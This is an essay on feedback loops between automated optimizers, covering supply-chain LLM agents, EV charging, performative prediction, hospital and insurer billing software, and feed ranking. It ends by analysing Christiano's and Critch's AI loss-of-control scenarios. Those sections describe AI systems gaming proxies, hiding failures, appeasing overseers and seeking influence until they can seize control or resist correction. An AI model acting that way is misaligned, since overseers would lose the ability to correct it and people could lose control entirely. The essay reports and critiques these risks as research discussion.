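Costs varied widely between runs even when the average was good. Over 30 identical games, Qwen's costs averaged 1,585 but reached 2,847 in the worst one. Its orders varied little between runs at the retailer but much more at the distributor and factory, a pattern Long and colleagues call "agent bullwhip". It persisted even when customers ordered exactly four units every week, so the agents must have created the variation. Taking a majority vote of 100 answers for each order did not help, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering policy rather than just giving unlucky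 single answers.

Further training greatly reduced the effect when Long and colleagues let one copy of Qwen learn from simulated games in all four roles, then put a separate copy of the trained model in each role with only local information. Average cost fell to 952 and the worst result to 1,353. When they instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, orders became only slightly steadier and extreme orders still occurred.

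Long and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination across the whole chain. But in their best version of the joint training, each decision was also rewarded according to the costs of the role that made it. The difference therefore probably came mainly from the shared experience, not from a reward for lowering everyone's costs. Sharing experience would be easier within one company than among four that keep their data private.

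Simpler measures also reduced costs. A cap on what each agent could spend, which prevents panic orders, lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered them by 18% and 25%, respectively. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped an older model a lot, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone.

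### When every device waits for the cheap hour

Power grids depend on people using electricity at different times. In 1,000 homes with 3-kilowatt heaters that each run a third of the time, about a third of the heaters are on at any moment, drawing about 1,000 kilowatts in total. If the thermostats all switch the heaters off for one expensive hour, the homes cool down, and all the heaters come on together when the price drops, drawing 3,000 kilowatts. The thermostats save their owners money and avoid the old peak, but they create a new one three times as high.

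Electric cars have the same problem on a larger scale, because a home charger can draw more power than everything else in the house. The weak point is usually the local transformer, which often serves fewer than a dozen homes in North America. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, tested the effect of cheaper off-peak charging with 202 cars in Alberta. The owners of 70 randomly chosen cars received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home at night or around midday. The owners of another 70 received the same payment at all hours but let software schedule their charging, and the rest formed a control group.

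Few of the cars were neighbours, so the economists grouped them in tens, as if each group shared a transformer, and compared their measured charging with realistic capacity limits. The off-peak payment moved charging out of the evening as intended, but so many cars then charged together that the simulated overloads more than doubled compared with those in the old peak hours. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) simulates the change in charging times too, calculating what would happen if recorded charging sessions were all delayed until midnight. On some days the new peak was well above the old one.

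*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews six studies based on field experiments or meter data, including the one in Alberta, and five of them found a new peak. In Danish meter data, 76% of overloads fell in the cheap night hours, with load up to 50% above a transformer's rating. Home charging was probably not the only cause, because the data included industrial sites as well as one neighbourhood with many electric cars.

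Simulations predict much larger peaks as more people buy electric cars, but Hirth found that 34 of 38 such studies treated the wholesale price as fixed. One car has no noticeable effect on that price, but millions charging in the cheapest hour would raise it, and it would then be cheaper to charge some of them at another time.

Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with a car that charges when power is cheap and can sell it back when it is expensive. After adjusting for the extra electricity the cars use, peak local demand rose by 260% when prices did not respond to charging and by 5% when they did. Without the adjustment, the peak would rise from 143 kilowatts to about 600 in the first case and 180 in the second. The table gives the same comparison under other assumptions.

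| Simulated case | Change in peak, fixed prices | Change in peak, responsive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | +260% | +5% |
| Cars charge but cannot sell power back | +119% | −6% |
| Chargers twice as powerful | +549% | +8% |
| Much more wind and solar power, as expected in 2035 | +264% | +43% |
| Same local share of cars, but in only a quarter of neighbourhoods | +260% | +78% |

*The overlooked price feedback* (2026) makes the same argument about home batteries. The main weakness is that a national price cannot reflect a local bottleneck. Electric cars concentrated in a few wealthy suburbs can overload the transformers there with little effect on the price.

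Hirth also calculates an equilibrium, the prices and charging times at which no owner would want to change anything, and assumes that the market reaches it. Chotibut and colleagues' drivers also had an equilibrium, but they overshot it. Chargers that all responded to yesterday's prices might overshoot too. In Germany, electricity retailers could prevent this by predicting how their customers' cars will respond and bidding accordingly. Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that they do not yet do so.

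Random start times can reduce a local peak. In a simulation of US neighbourhoods that Hirth reviews, they lowered the peak by 5%, whereas letting cars start charging as soon as the cheap period began raised it by 20%. A price that reflects the load on the local transformer can also work. In a field experiment in Utrecht that combined such a price with limits on how much power cars could draw at the lowest rates, the transformers were congested 1.3% of the time instead of 1.6%.

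Central scheduling solved the problem most directly in Alberta. The software made cars in the same group take turns charging while trying to have each one ready by its owner's departure time, and it reduced evening overloads without adding new ones at night. Active users overrode it less than 1% of the time. But 20 of the 70 centrally scheduled cars left the experiment, compared with nine in the group paid to charge off-peak. Software problems, especially with Teslas, explain part of the difference, but Bailey and colleagues could not rule out that some owners disliked giving up control.

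## Models that change what they measure in hospitals, insurance and media

Most of the charging simulations that Hirth reviewed treated the electricity price as fixed. Builders of predictive models often treat people's behavior as fixed too. A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges her a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example to introduce what they call performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

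### A forecast that helps make itself true

When people's behaviour changes, firms usually retrain their models on newer data. If the old model caused the change, the new one will change behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining it gives back the same model.

An invented example shows how retraining can get there. Suppose a share *μ* of borrowers would default if the bank's predictions had no effect, and that a predicted default rate of *θ* makes the actual rate

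*μ* + 0.6*θ*.

If *μ* is 2%, a model trained on data from before it was used predicts 2%. Once the bank acts on that prediction, 3.2% of borrowers default. The retrained model predicts 3.2%, and the rate rises to 3.92%. With further retraining, the rate approaches 5%, or 2.5*μ*. The model then predicts 5% and 5% of borrowers default, so the model appears accurate when checked, even though three-fifths of those defaults would not have happened without the predictions.

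Retraining settles here because the feedback gain is 0.6, so each change in the prediction causes a smaller change in the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically if *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, *γ* is a lower limit on how sharply the model's error curves upward away from the best fit, and *β* is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change. When this condition fails, retraining may not settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 whenever it predicts more, so the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

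A stable model does not always have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with biased coins whose bias grows with the prediction. Suppose a coin would land heads 60% of the time without any prediction, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.3 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is about 64.3%, which matches the resulting chance of heads. But a forecast of 75% has a lower average squared error, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast moves the chance of heads further from 50%, the point at which outcomes are hardest to predict. A program that adjusted its forecasts by trial and error to minimise squared error could therefore make people more predictable, without any representation of its influence on them.

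### Two models that each pass their own test

Suppose two banks lend to the same borrowers, and each bank's prediction affects the default rate as strongly as before. The rate is then *μ* + 0.6*θ*₁ + 0.6*θ*₂. Either model alone would settle at 5%. If both banks retrain at the same time, the combined gain is 1.2.

| Training round | Predicted default rate, one bank | Predicted default rate, two banks |
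|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 51.9% |

These numbers are only an illustration. Real lenders would have stopped lending long before half their borrowers defaulted, and 0.6 is probably far too strong an effect. But the example shows why testing models separately is not enough. Even testing one model while holding the other fixed would not help, because each test would end with a stable and accurate model. If the second bank kept predicting 5% while the first retrained, the first would settle at 12.5%. If the first then kept predicting 12.5% while the second retrained, the second would settle at 23.75%.

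In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google distinguish direct feedback loops, where a model influences its own future training data, from hidden feedback loops, where two systems influence each other through the world. On a web page, one system might choose the products and another the reviews, so improving one changes what users click on in the other. Hidden loops can also link systems at different companies. For example, a bug in one investment company's stock-prediction model can affect the trading of another company's model. The paper adds that these loops are harder to notice when they develop gradually, as they may if the companies rarely update their models.

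*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a condition under which retraining settles when several models influence one another. It uses a grid in which each entry is a limit on how far a change in one model can move another model's best fit. The grid's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks with each round of retraining. If the radius is below 1 and each model has a single well-defined best fit, retraining settles. In the two-bank example, all four entries are 0.6 and the radius is 1.2.

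The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. Suppose four models stand in a ring and each influences only the next, with a strength of 0.6. An older test, which combines all the influences into one number, gives 1.2 and cannot show whether retraining will settle. The spectral radius is 0.6, so it does settle. Even when retraining settles, a disturbance can grow before it fades. Suppose two models each influence themselves with a strength of 0.6, and the first also influences the second with a strength of 5, but the second has no influence on the first. A disturbance of 1 in the first model then grows to 6 in the second before fading.

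Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases above the threshold of 1 in which no learner that sees only its own data can avoid losses that keep accumulating over a limited period. This result is weaker than the two-bank table might suggest, because they do not claim that every system above the threshold fails.

Predictions can also push the outcome the other way, as when a forecast of a traffic jam keeps drivers at home. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study what happens when several such models predict the same outcome. If the models' learning rates are low enough, they settle on predictions that are both stable and as accurate as possible. But at any fixed learning rate, however low, some systems become chaotic once enough models join. The proof closely follows Chotibut and colleagues' proof about drivers who overshoot. Piliouras and Yu suggest hedge funds as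 an example, because their forecasts move the prices they forecast, but don't test this on market data.

This would be hard to do. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that estimating one entry of their grid requires finding out how one firm's model would have changed if another firm had used a different model. Anything that affects both firms at once can look like influence between them. The same difficulty arises in hospitals and media, where the evidence is mostly trends, testimony and experiments on one side of the loop.

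### Hospitals' coding software and insurers' reviewers

In a loan simulator that Perdomo and colleagues built, applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines, but their actual chance of default stays the same. US insurers accuse hospitals of something similar. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, assigns each hospital stay one of three severity levels and pays a different amount for each. An extra diagnosis on the record can move a patient up a level even if her treatment does not change. Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar y qué hacen las aseguradoras* (2026) describes software that reads laboratory results and doctors' notes to find such diagnoses. Many of these diagnoses, such as mild anaemia after surgery, follow from a single laboratory value.

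Insurers also use software to check bills and to decide on prior authorisation, the approval that doctors must get before some treatments. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning for at least some tasks. Hospitals use the number of diagnoses that raise payment as a proxy for how ill their patients are, and insurers use money not paid out as a proxy for unnecessary care avoided.

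In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of US insurers and so an interested party, estimated the extra cost to its members' plans at $942 million over two years. It attributed about 70% of this to diagnoses added without a change in care. Among major bowel procedures, the share billed at the highest complexity rose from 20.2% in 2023 to 22.7% in 2025, while the share of simple cases fell from 36.6% to 32.8%.

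The association's main evidence is a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. At the hospitals where coding had grown most, anaemia diagnoses were 38% more common than at similar hospitals, but 16.9% of the diagnosed patients received a transfusion, compared with 19.3% elsewhere. For every 100 diagnosed patients at a comparison hospital, about 19 received a transfusion. A hospital of the same size where coding had grown most would have 138 diagnosed patients, of whom about 23 received one, so the 38 extra diagnoses came with about four extra transfusions. This fits software that records many mild cases, but it does not show that the diagnoses were wrong, because a mild case can be real and transfusion is not the only treatment for anaemia.

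Hospitals reply that their patients are older and sicker than before, and the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. The software companies say their tools correct years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, objected that an earlier study by the insurers confused better documentation with aggressive billing.

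That earlier study, published in March 2026, has other weaknesses. BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* reports that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024 across plans with 62 million members, and attributes about a fifth of the rise, or under two percentage points, to coding. According to Becker's, in *BCBS study*, the share of maternity patients diagnosed with one form of anaemia tripled, from roughly 4% to more than 12%, at the 10% of hospitals where case complexity had grown fastest. But a large rise is to be expected when hospitals are selected for rapid growth in complexity. The association also projected national costs of about $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. BCBSA's *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* says only that this spending "may be tied to" AI,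 and Digital Health Insights notes that the link is not definitive.

Even accurate coding can raise costs if payment depends on it. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, makes this point about ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. They save each doctor only about two hours a year, but they record more of what makes a visit complex. One hospital group billed 5% more visits at the highest level, which brought in over $1,000 more per clinician each month, according to HIT Consultant.

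This increase may stop once a hospital has recorded every diagnosis that a patient's tests support, because software that codes accurately would have nothing left to add. Costs would then settle at a higher level, like the default rate at the single bank. The head of UnitedHealthcare, a large insurer, also expects AI-driven cost increases not to last, according to *UnitedHealthcare CEO* in Becker's. UnitedHealthcare's parent company has an interest on both sides, since it also sells AI coding software that more than 100 hospital groups use.

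### Whether the two sides' software drives the other

The insurers' response could turn a one-time increase into a feedback loop. Some now downcode across the board, which means paying for a lower level of complexity than the doctor billed. A clinic without AI software then receives less for the same records, partly because of the software other hospitals use, and so has a new reason to buy it. HIT Consultant mentions small and rural providers as the likely losers, but PHTI says that nobody yet knows the effect of these cuts.

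Prior authorisation shows most clearly how both sides could save money on each step and still spend more in total. PHTI cites estimates that each submission costs the insurer $40–50 and the doctor or hospital $20–30, or about $70 together. If automation cut this to $35 but requests that once took one round now took three, the total would rise to $105, even though each organisation could truthfully report that it had halved its cost per round.

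The workshop's participants, who came from hospitals, insurers, technology firms and government, described something similar. Several had seen what they called "bot wars", in which automated messages multiplied the exchanges over a single request. One said that "Bots don't get tired of asking questions", so the queue of requests to review kept growing. PHTI found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once software costs were included. These accounts are anonymous, and PHTI gives no count of messages before and after automation.

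Appeals could add another feedback loop. Patients or doctors appeal only 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, but 82% of those appeals succeed. Of every 100 denials, about ten are overturned and 88 go unchallenged. The 82% rate may not apply to the unchallenged denials, since people probably appeal the strongest cases first. KFF notes that insurers' models can learn from past claims. If a model's training data counted every unchallenged denial as correct, most of its mistakes would be labelled as good decisions. Cheap automated appeals would expose more of those mistakes, which would help patients but also give insurers more paperwork to automate.

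Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that advises the industry, reports in *Payers, Providers Can Curb The AI Arms Race In Revenue Cycle* that insurers' claim reviews recover less money as hospitals get better at coding their claims. The finance chief of McLaren Health Care told reporters that his hospitals search their records because insurers' AI searches the same records for claims to deny. But a vice-president of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association denies that insurers use AI nearly as much as hospitals do.

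Patients and employers bear much of the burden of disputes between hospitals and insurers, whichever side is right, because higher hospital bills raise premiums and a disputed request can delay treatment. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025) describes lawsuits in which patients allege that UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana used AI to deny care without human oversight. Denials were already common before the latest tools. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare denied 22.7% of Medicare Advantage requests for care after a hospital stay, according to the US Senate.

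The billing figures alone show one badly chosen target. A rule that pays more for each recorded diagnosis would reward better recording software even if insurers never responded. Interaction between the two sides' programs is plausible, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Stronger evidence would come from comparing requests that software handled on both sides with similar requests where only one side used it, and recording how many rounds each took and its final cost.

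### Engagement ranking and the publishers who write for it

Social media companies rank posts by how likely they predict a user is to click, comment or share. They treat this engagement as a proxy for what users find worth reading. Publishers and political parties in turn try to produce posts that rank highly, and they use reach or clicks as a proxy for an informed or loyal audience. Hacker and colleagues include engagement-optimising feeds in their account of systemic risk because such feeds may create echo chambers that erode public debate.

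The most direct evidence of a loop comes from Facebook's internal documents, which Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021. In 2018 the company changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions". Under one scoring system, a like earned one point and a substantial comment earned 30, regardless of tone. Facebook researchers later warned that publishers and parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it produced more comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

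That figure is the team's own estimate, and a party that has chosen to run a negative campaign has a reason to blame an algorithm. Still, the documents describe one side adapting to a specific change by the other, which the hospital billing data do not show. The adapting side was mostly people, so the loop was more between a program and its users than between two models.

Publishers have also automated part of their work. The website Upworthy tested several headlines for the same story on different readers and kept the one that drew the most clicks. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed these tests in 2023 and found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2.3%. A testing program that counted only clicks would therefore tend to choose more negative headlines, without any data on how readers felt afterwards. The study does not show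 how much the ranking of social media feeds added to this effect.

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in 2023 by comparing the posts it selected for each user with the newest posts from accounts that user followed. The ranking showed more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. The ranking program's target is enough to explain the harm, because the program selected from posts that already existed. The harm falls on readers and on publishers who lose their audience when they decline to write in the same style.

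Experiments on users' opinions have given weaker results. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

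A smaller experiment did find an effect. During the 2024 US campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank users' feeds on X. Showing people fewer or more posts hostile to political opponents changed how warmly they felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The two results don't contradict each other, because the extension changed exposure to one kind of post, whereas Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking.

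Neither experiment could test the loop with publishers. A publisher gains nothing by changing its style for a few thousand users whose feeds differ from everyone else's, so both groups in each experiment saw posts written for the ordinary ranking. The null result is good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months did little to that person's politics, but it is little evidence of what publishers would have written if nobody's feed had rewarded engagement. To find out, a platform would have to change its ranking for a whole country or language and compare what publishers did there and elsewhere.

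## Slow loss of control in the stories of Christiano and Critch

Facebook could have reversed the ranking rule it chose in 2018, and US authorities can still change how Medicare pays for extra diagnoses. Some AI researchers worry that people will later lose the ability to make such corrections, even if no machine attacks anyone. They argue mostly through stories about the future, so readers have to judge whether each step follows from the one before. If a step needs a general agent, meaning an AI system that can plan across many domains, the story is only weak evidence about narrow optimizers.

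### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. He told the best-known of these stories in *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I, which he labels "going out with a whimper", rests on roughly four premises:

1. Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A campaign can try many messages on Bob and keep the ones that make him vote for Alice. It can't learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.
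2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.
3. Institutions come to run on proxies. Companies pursue profit, at first mostly by serving customers and eventually mostly by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding failures.
4. People lose the ability to notice or correct the problem. At first they replace bad proxies and add restrictions. Once the system is too complicated for that, they need automated help, which also pursues something measurable. Eventually millions of optimizers work against any large reform.

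Goodhart's law already describes how targets drift away from their purpose. Christiano adds that people may eventually be unable to replace the targets. In his story, nobody can identify the day things went wrong. People get richer for a while, and intellectuals disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down soon falls behind economically and militarily. Human values survive as only one influence among many.

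Part II, "going out with a bang", depends on systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that sought influence for its own ends would try to score well, because good results would earn it more responsibility. Such systems could behave usefully until a war or cyberattack gave them a chance to take control. They would need a detailed understanding of the world, so they fall outside the definition of a narrow optimizer, but Part I does not obviously depend on influence-seeking systems.

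In the comments on his post, Christiano wrote that people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so neither part was his main forecast. He also conceded to Carl Shulman, another researcher, that the period in Part I might last only about a year before a takeover by force. A loss of control could therefore be quick even if it felt gradual to the people involved.

### Whether people would notice in time

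*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by LessWrong user Grue_Slinky, raises three objections, one of which is that people usually notice when a new method gives silly answers. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented a practical way to solve a large class of optimization problems. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer chose. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he took vinegar off the list, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for an ordinary diet.

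Other forum users replied that Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything. A system that acts on its own gives people less opportunity to check its decisions first, and its mistakes may be subtler than 500 gallons of vinegar. One reply added that the story applies only once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps over 90%, which has no historical precedent. This condition means that Dantzig's example doesn't count against the story, but also that little historical evidence can support it.

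Grue_Slinky also pointed out that machine learning was already widespread by the end of the 2010s, with no clear sign of the predicted failure. People responded by citing biased algorithms, whose fairness is hard to measure, and social media feeds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed that feeds make users' views more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict. Experiments with users' feeds during two US election campaigns only weakly support his claim.

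The remaining objection is that measurability is only one of machine learning's limits, so it is unclear why that one in particular should lead to disaster. Machine learning also needs a lot of data, for example, and a country's yearly GDP figures provide a few hundred data points at most. A commenter answered that better methods would probably overcome the other limits, while the gap between what people measure and what they mean was the most likely to remain.

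Tobias Baumann raised a related objection with Christiano, that human organisations already chase easy targets and a sufficiently general AI should be able to pursue harder ones. Christiano agreed that AI need not prefer measurable goals. He was describing the methods he thought people would use, which try many things and do more of what works. The objection applies less to narrow optimizers, which have measurable targets by definition.

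Shulman doubted that the world could stay halfway between control and disaster. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he argued, they would use it to improve alignment further and to undo harms such as feeds optimized for clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost everything. His hopeful case depends on people being able to check the AI's help, because a system with a slightly wrong target might also propose slightly wrong repairs.

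### How a mistake could become permanent

Christiano's post is vague about why people couldn't eventually recover. Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) proposes five mechanisms that could prevent recovery and looks for historical examples of each. The table adds a judgment on whether each mechanism could work in a world with only narrow systems. The judgment on opposition follows Clarke, and the others are inferences.

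| Mechanism | Historical example | With only narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives: anyone who abstains falls behind | Power companies that kept burning fossil fuels | Works |
| Regulatory capture: people who profit block new rules | Five oil companies' €251 million of lobbying in the EU | Works, because people do the lobbying |
| Genuine ambiguity: measured results look good | Early trade with the British, which made the Māori richer | Works |
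| Dependency: people lose the means or skills to go back | Farming communities too large to return to hunting and gathering | Depends on how much work the systems take over |
| Opposition: the systems resist correction | British confiscations and wars in New Zealand | Works only in small ways |

Clarke expects the incentives, lobbying and ambiguity to delay a correction, and expects dependency and opposition to make the failure permanent. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented that dependency and opposition were also his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

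Clarke considers New Zealand the closest analogy. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants. Trade with the British brought guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars against tribes that had them. Each tribe therefore gained by trading, but together they lost much of their land. In 1848, the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars.

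The British could plan, negotiate and fight, so their example is better evidence about losing control to general agents than to narrow programs. The spread of farming involved no such opponent and fits narrow systems better. Farming may have made people less healthy for thousands of years, although some of the evidence is disputed. Clarke, who picked cases where lock-in happened, calls them far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same mechanisms failed.

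He also asks how bad the result would be. CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, initially seemed to make cities safer. But officers had an incentive to leave crimes out of the statistics. At one point, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If they were right, the statistics left out about two thirds of the crimes still being committed.

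People eventually found out, partly because they could ask officers what they were doing. Clarke worries that learned systems will be harder to question. Shah replied that researchers can inspect a model more easily than a human brain, but another commenter pointed out that it is easier to get an explanation of a front page from a newspaper editor than an explanation of a feed from Facebook's algorithm.

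Whether the systems are narrow matters most for whether they would resist human attempts to correct them. Clarke imagines an AI police service that has until the end of the day to minimise complaints. It might give better protection to people who don't complain, but it would not start a campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, because the benefit would come too late. A more general system could try to cut funding for research into better targets or undermine the leaders of a protest movement. Christiano later said that misaligned power-seeking is the main way this kind of failure becomes permanent. Part I therefore relies on general planning for its most important step, from temporary mismanagement to a lasting loss of control.

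Donald Hobson, in another comment on Christiano's post, described a world whose most advanced AI systems learn by trial and error within a fixed range of actions. A program that controls a city's traffic lights might send drivers in circles, because moving cars don't count as a jam, but it would not hack the lights in another city. A program rewarded for low crime figures might make the crime report form longer. People would spot that trick and block it, and the program would have to fail many times before it found one they missed. Hobson did not expect such a world to be much worse aligned with human interests than modern capitalism.

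His argument assumes that people keep checking and can switch the programs off without unacceptable losses, which competition and dependency might prevent. With only narrow systems, Part I describes a society with many poor targets and statistics that make results look better than they are, where reform is difficult and the people who benefit resist it. That could do serious harm for decades, but the programs would do little to stop people from changing the targets.

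### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Andrew Critch's account centres on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to keep its course whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

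Critch's main story is the production web. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies turn it into management software. The software reads a firm's accounts and messages, recommends more profitable decisions and soon directs the staff itself. Firms that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they need nothing from firms outside the web.

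Consumers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

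Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules and grow quickly, and the rest follow or fall behind. All the versions end in extinction, because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down a single system or company may not be enough, since another could take its place under the same competitive pressure.

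The booksellers' price spiral was not robust in this sense, since a price ceiling in either program would have ended it. Hospital billing is closer to robust, because a hospital that gave up its coding software would lose income, and the other hospitals would still have as much reason to keep theirs.

The three versions are not independent evidence, because one person wrote them all to illustrate the same idea. The process also depends on sufficiently strong competitive pressure. Critch acknowledges that races to the top, in which competitors raise their safety standards, have precedents too, and that competition probably works differently across industries. To show that a process is robust, one would therefore have to find out what happens when a major participant leaves or changes its behaviour.

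### Which decision would harm the owners?

In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why the automated firms would pursue production at all if they were aligned with their shareholders. He wanted Critch to name a decision by an aligned automated chief executive that would harm the firm's owners. He argued that such an executive could automate and trade as fast as any other and still pass the proceeds on to shareholders. It could warn the board if it saw a catastrophe coming, and if food ran short, it could work as hard to secure food as other machines worked to secure electricity.

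Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can add up. The number 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. (The comparison assumes that each decision compounds the error and that nobody corrects it along the way.)

In Critch's more concrete answer, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated executive to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board goes ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Each board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to agree to do so, which Critch calls a bargaining failure.

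An invented example shows how that could happen. Two firms each earn 10 when both boards supervise closely. A firm that stops supervising takes 3 from a rival that still supervises, but poor decisions cost its owners 1. If only one firm stops, it earns 12 and the other earns 7. If both stop, each earns 9. Each firm earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, so both stop and earn 9 instead of 10.

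The example also shows why Christiano's question is a good one. If the owners lost more than 3 from the poor decisions, each firm would do better to start supervising again. Competition alone makes owners accept a loss only if it is smaller than what they would otherwise lose to a rival. That limit is high if losing means bankruptcy, but a catastrophe still requires that the harm either fall on outsiders or grow after the board can no longer take back control.

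Christiano thought Critch was describing ordinary misalignment. To him, an executive that keeps its owners happy at every check while drifting away from what they want is a central example of what alignment research should prevent. Critch replied that the production web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, while each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it continue. Another participant suggested that their underlying disagreement was about how hard the checks would be. If a small team could do a check in a couple of days, the executive is only slightly misaligned and competition is the main problem. If a check takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, the system was already badly misaligned.

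Testing a component by itself could help separate the two cases. A board could leave its executive unsupervised in a simulated company and then ask for the assets back. If the executive refused, the problem would be in the executive itself. If every firm's executive passed and the boards still couldn't agree to slow down, the harm would come from interaction.

They also disagreed about how much firms would gain by neglecting human needs. Christiano thought the gain was tiny. Suppose owners save 99% of their income on average, and one saves only 95% and spends the rest on people. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31%.

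Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he thought small advantages could be decisive early on. A business culture focused only on power might make one country more productive, and its rivals might copy that culture to keep up. He also expected the power-seeking parts of each society to cooperate well. Christiano asked for an example, since a US manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would lose out to one that charged for them. Critch replied that automated firms would be better at finding deals that benefit both sides. This would explain more trade, but not why the owners would stop receiving the profits.

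Shulman added that a few governments have enough power to stop such a race. He expected honest AI advisers to warn those governments' leaders that they too would die, and he pointed out that the same governments have so far avoided nuclear war. He concluded that most of the risk would be removed if each AI system were reasonably well aligned with its user.

Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures will gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3%. These were his personal estimates, and he said they were well below those he had made three years earlier.

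The production web requires general planning from the first step, because software that can run a company, settle disputes among its staff and negotiate with suppliers is a general agent. The agents in use in 2026 make this premise less hypothetical than it was in 2021, but the story is still not about narrow optimizers. With only narrow systems, firms might still cut back on slow human checks to keep up with their rivals. But the web could not become independent of people, because they would have to design new factories, arrange unfamiliar deals and work with governments.

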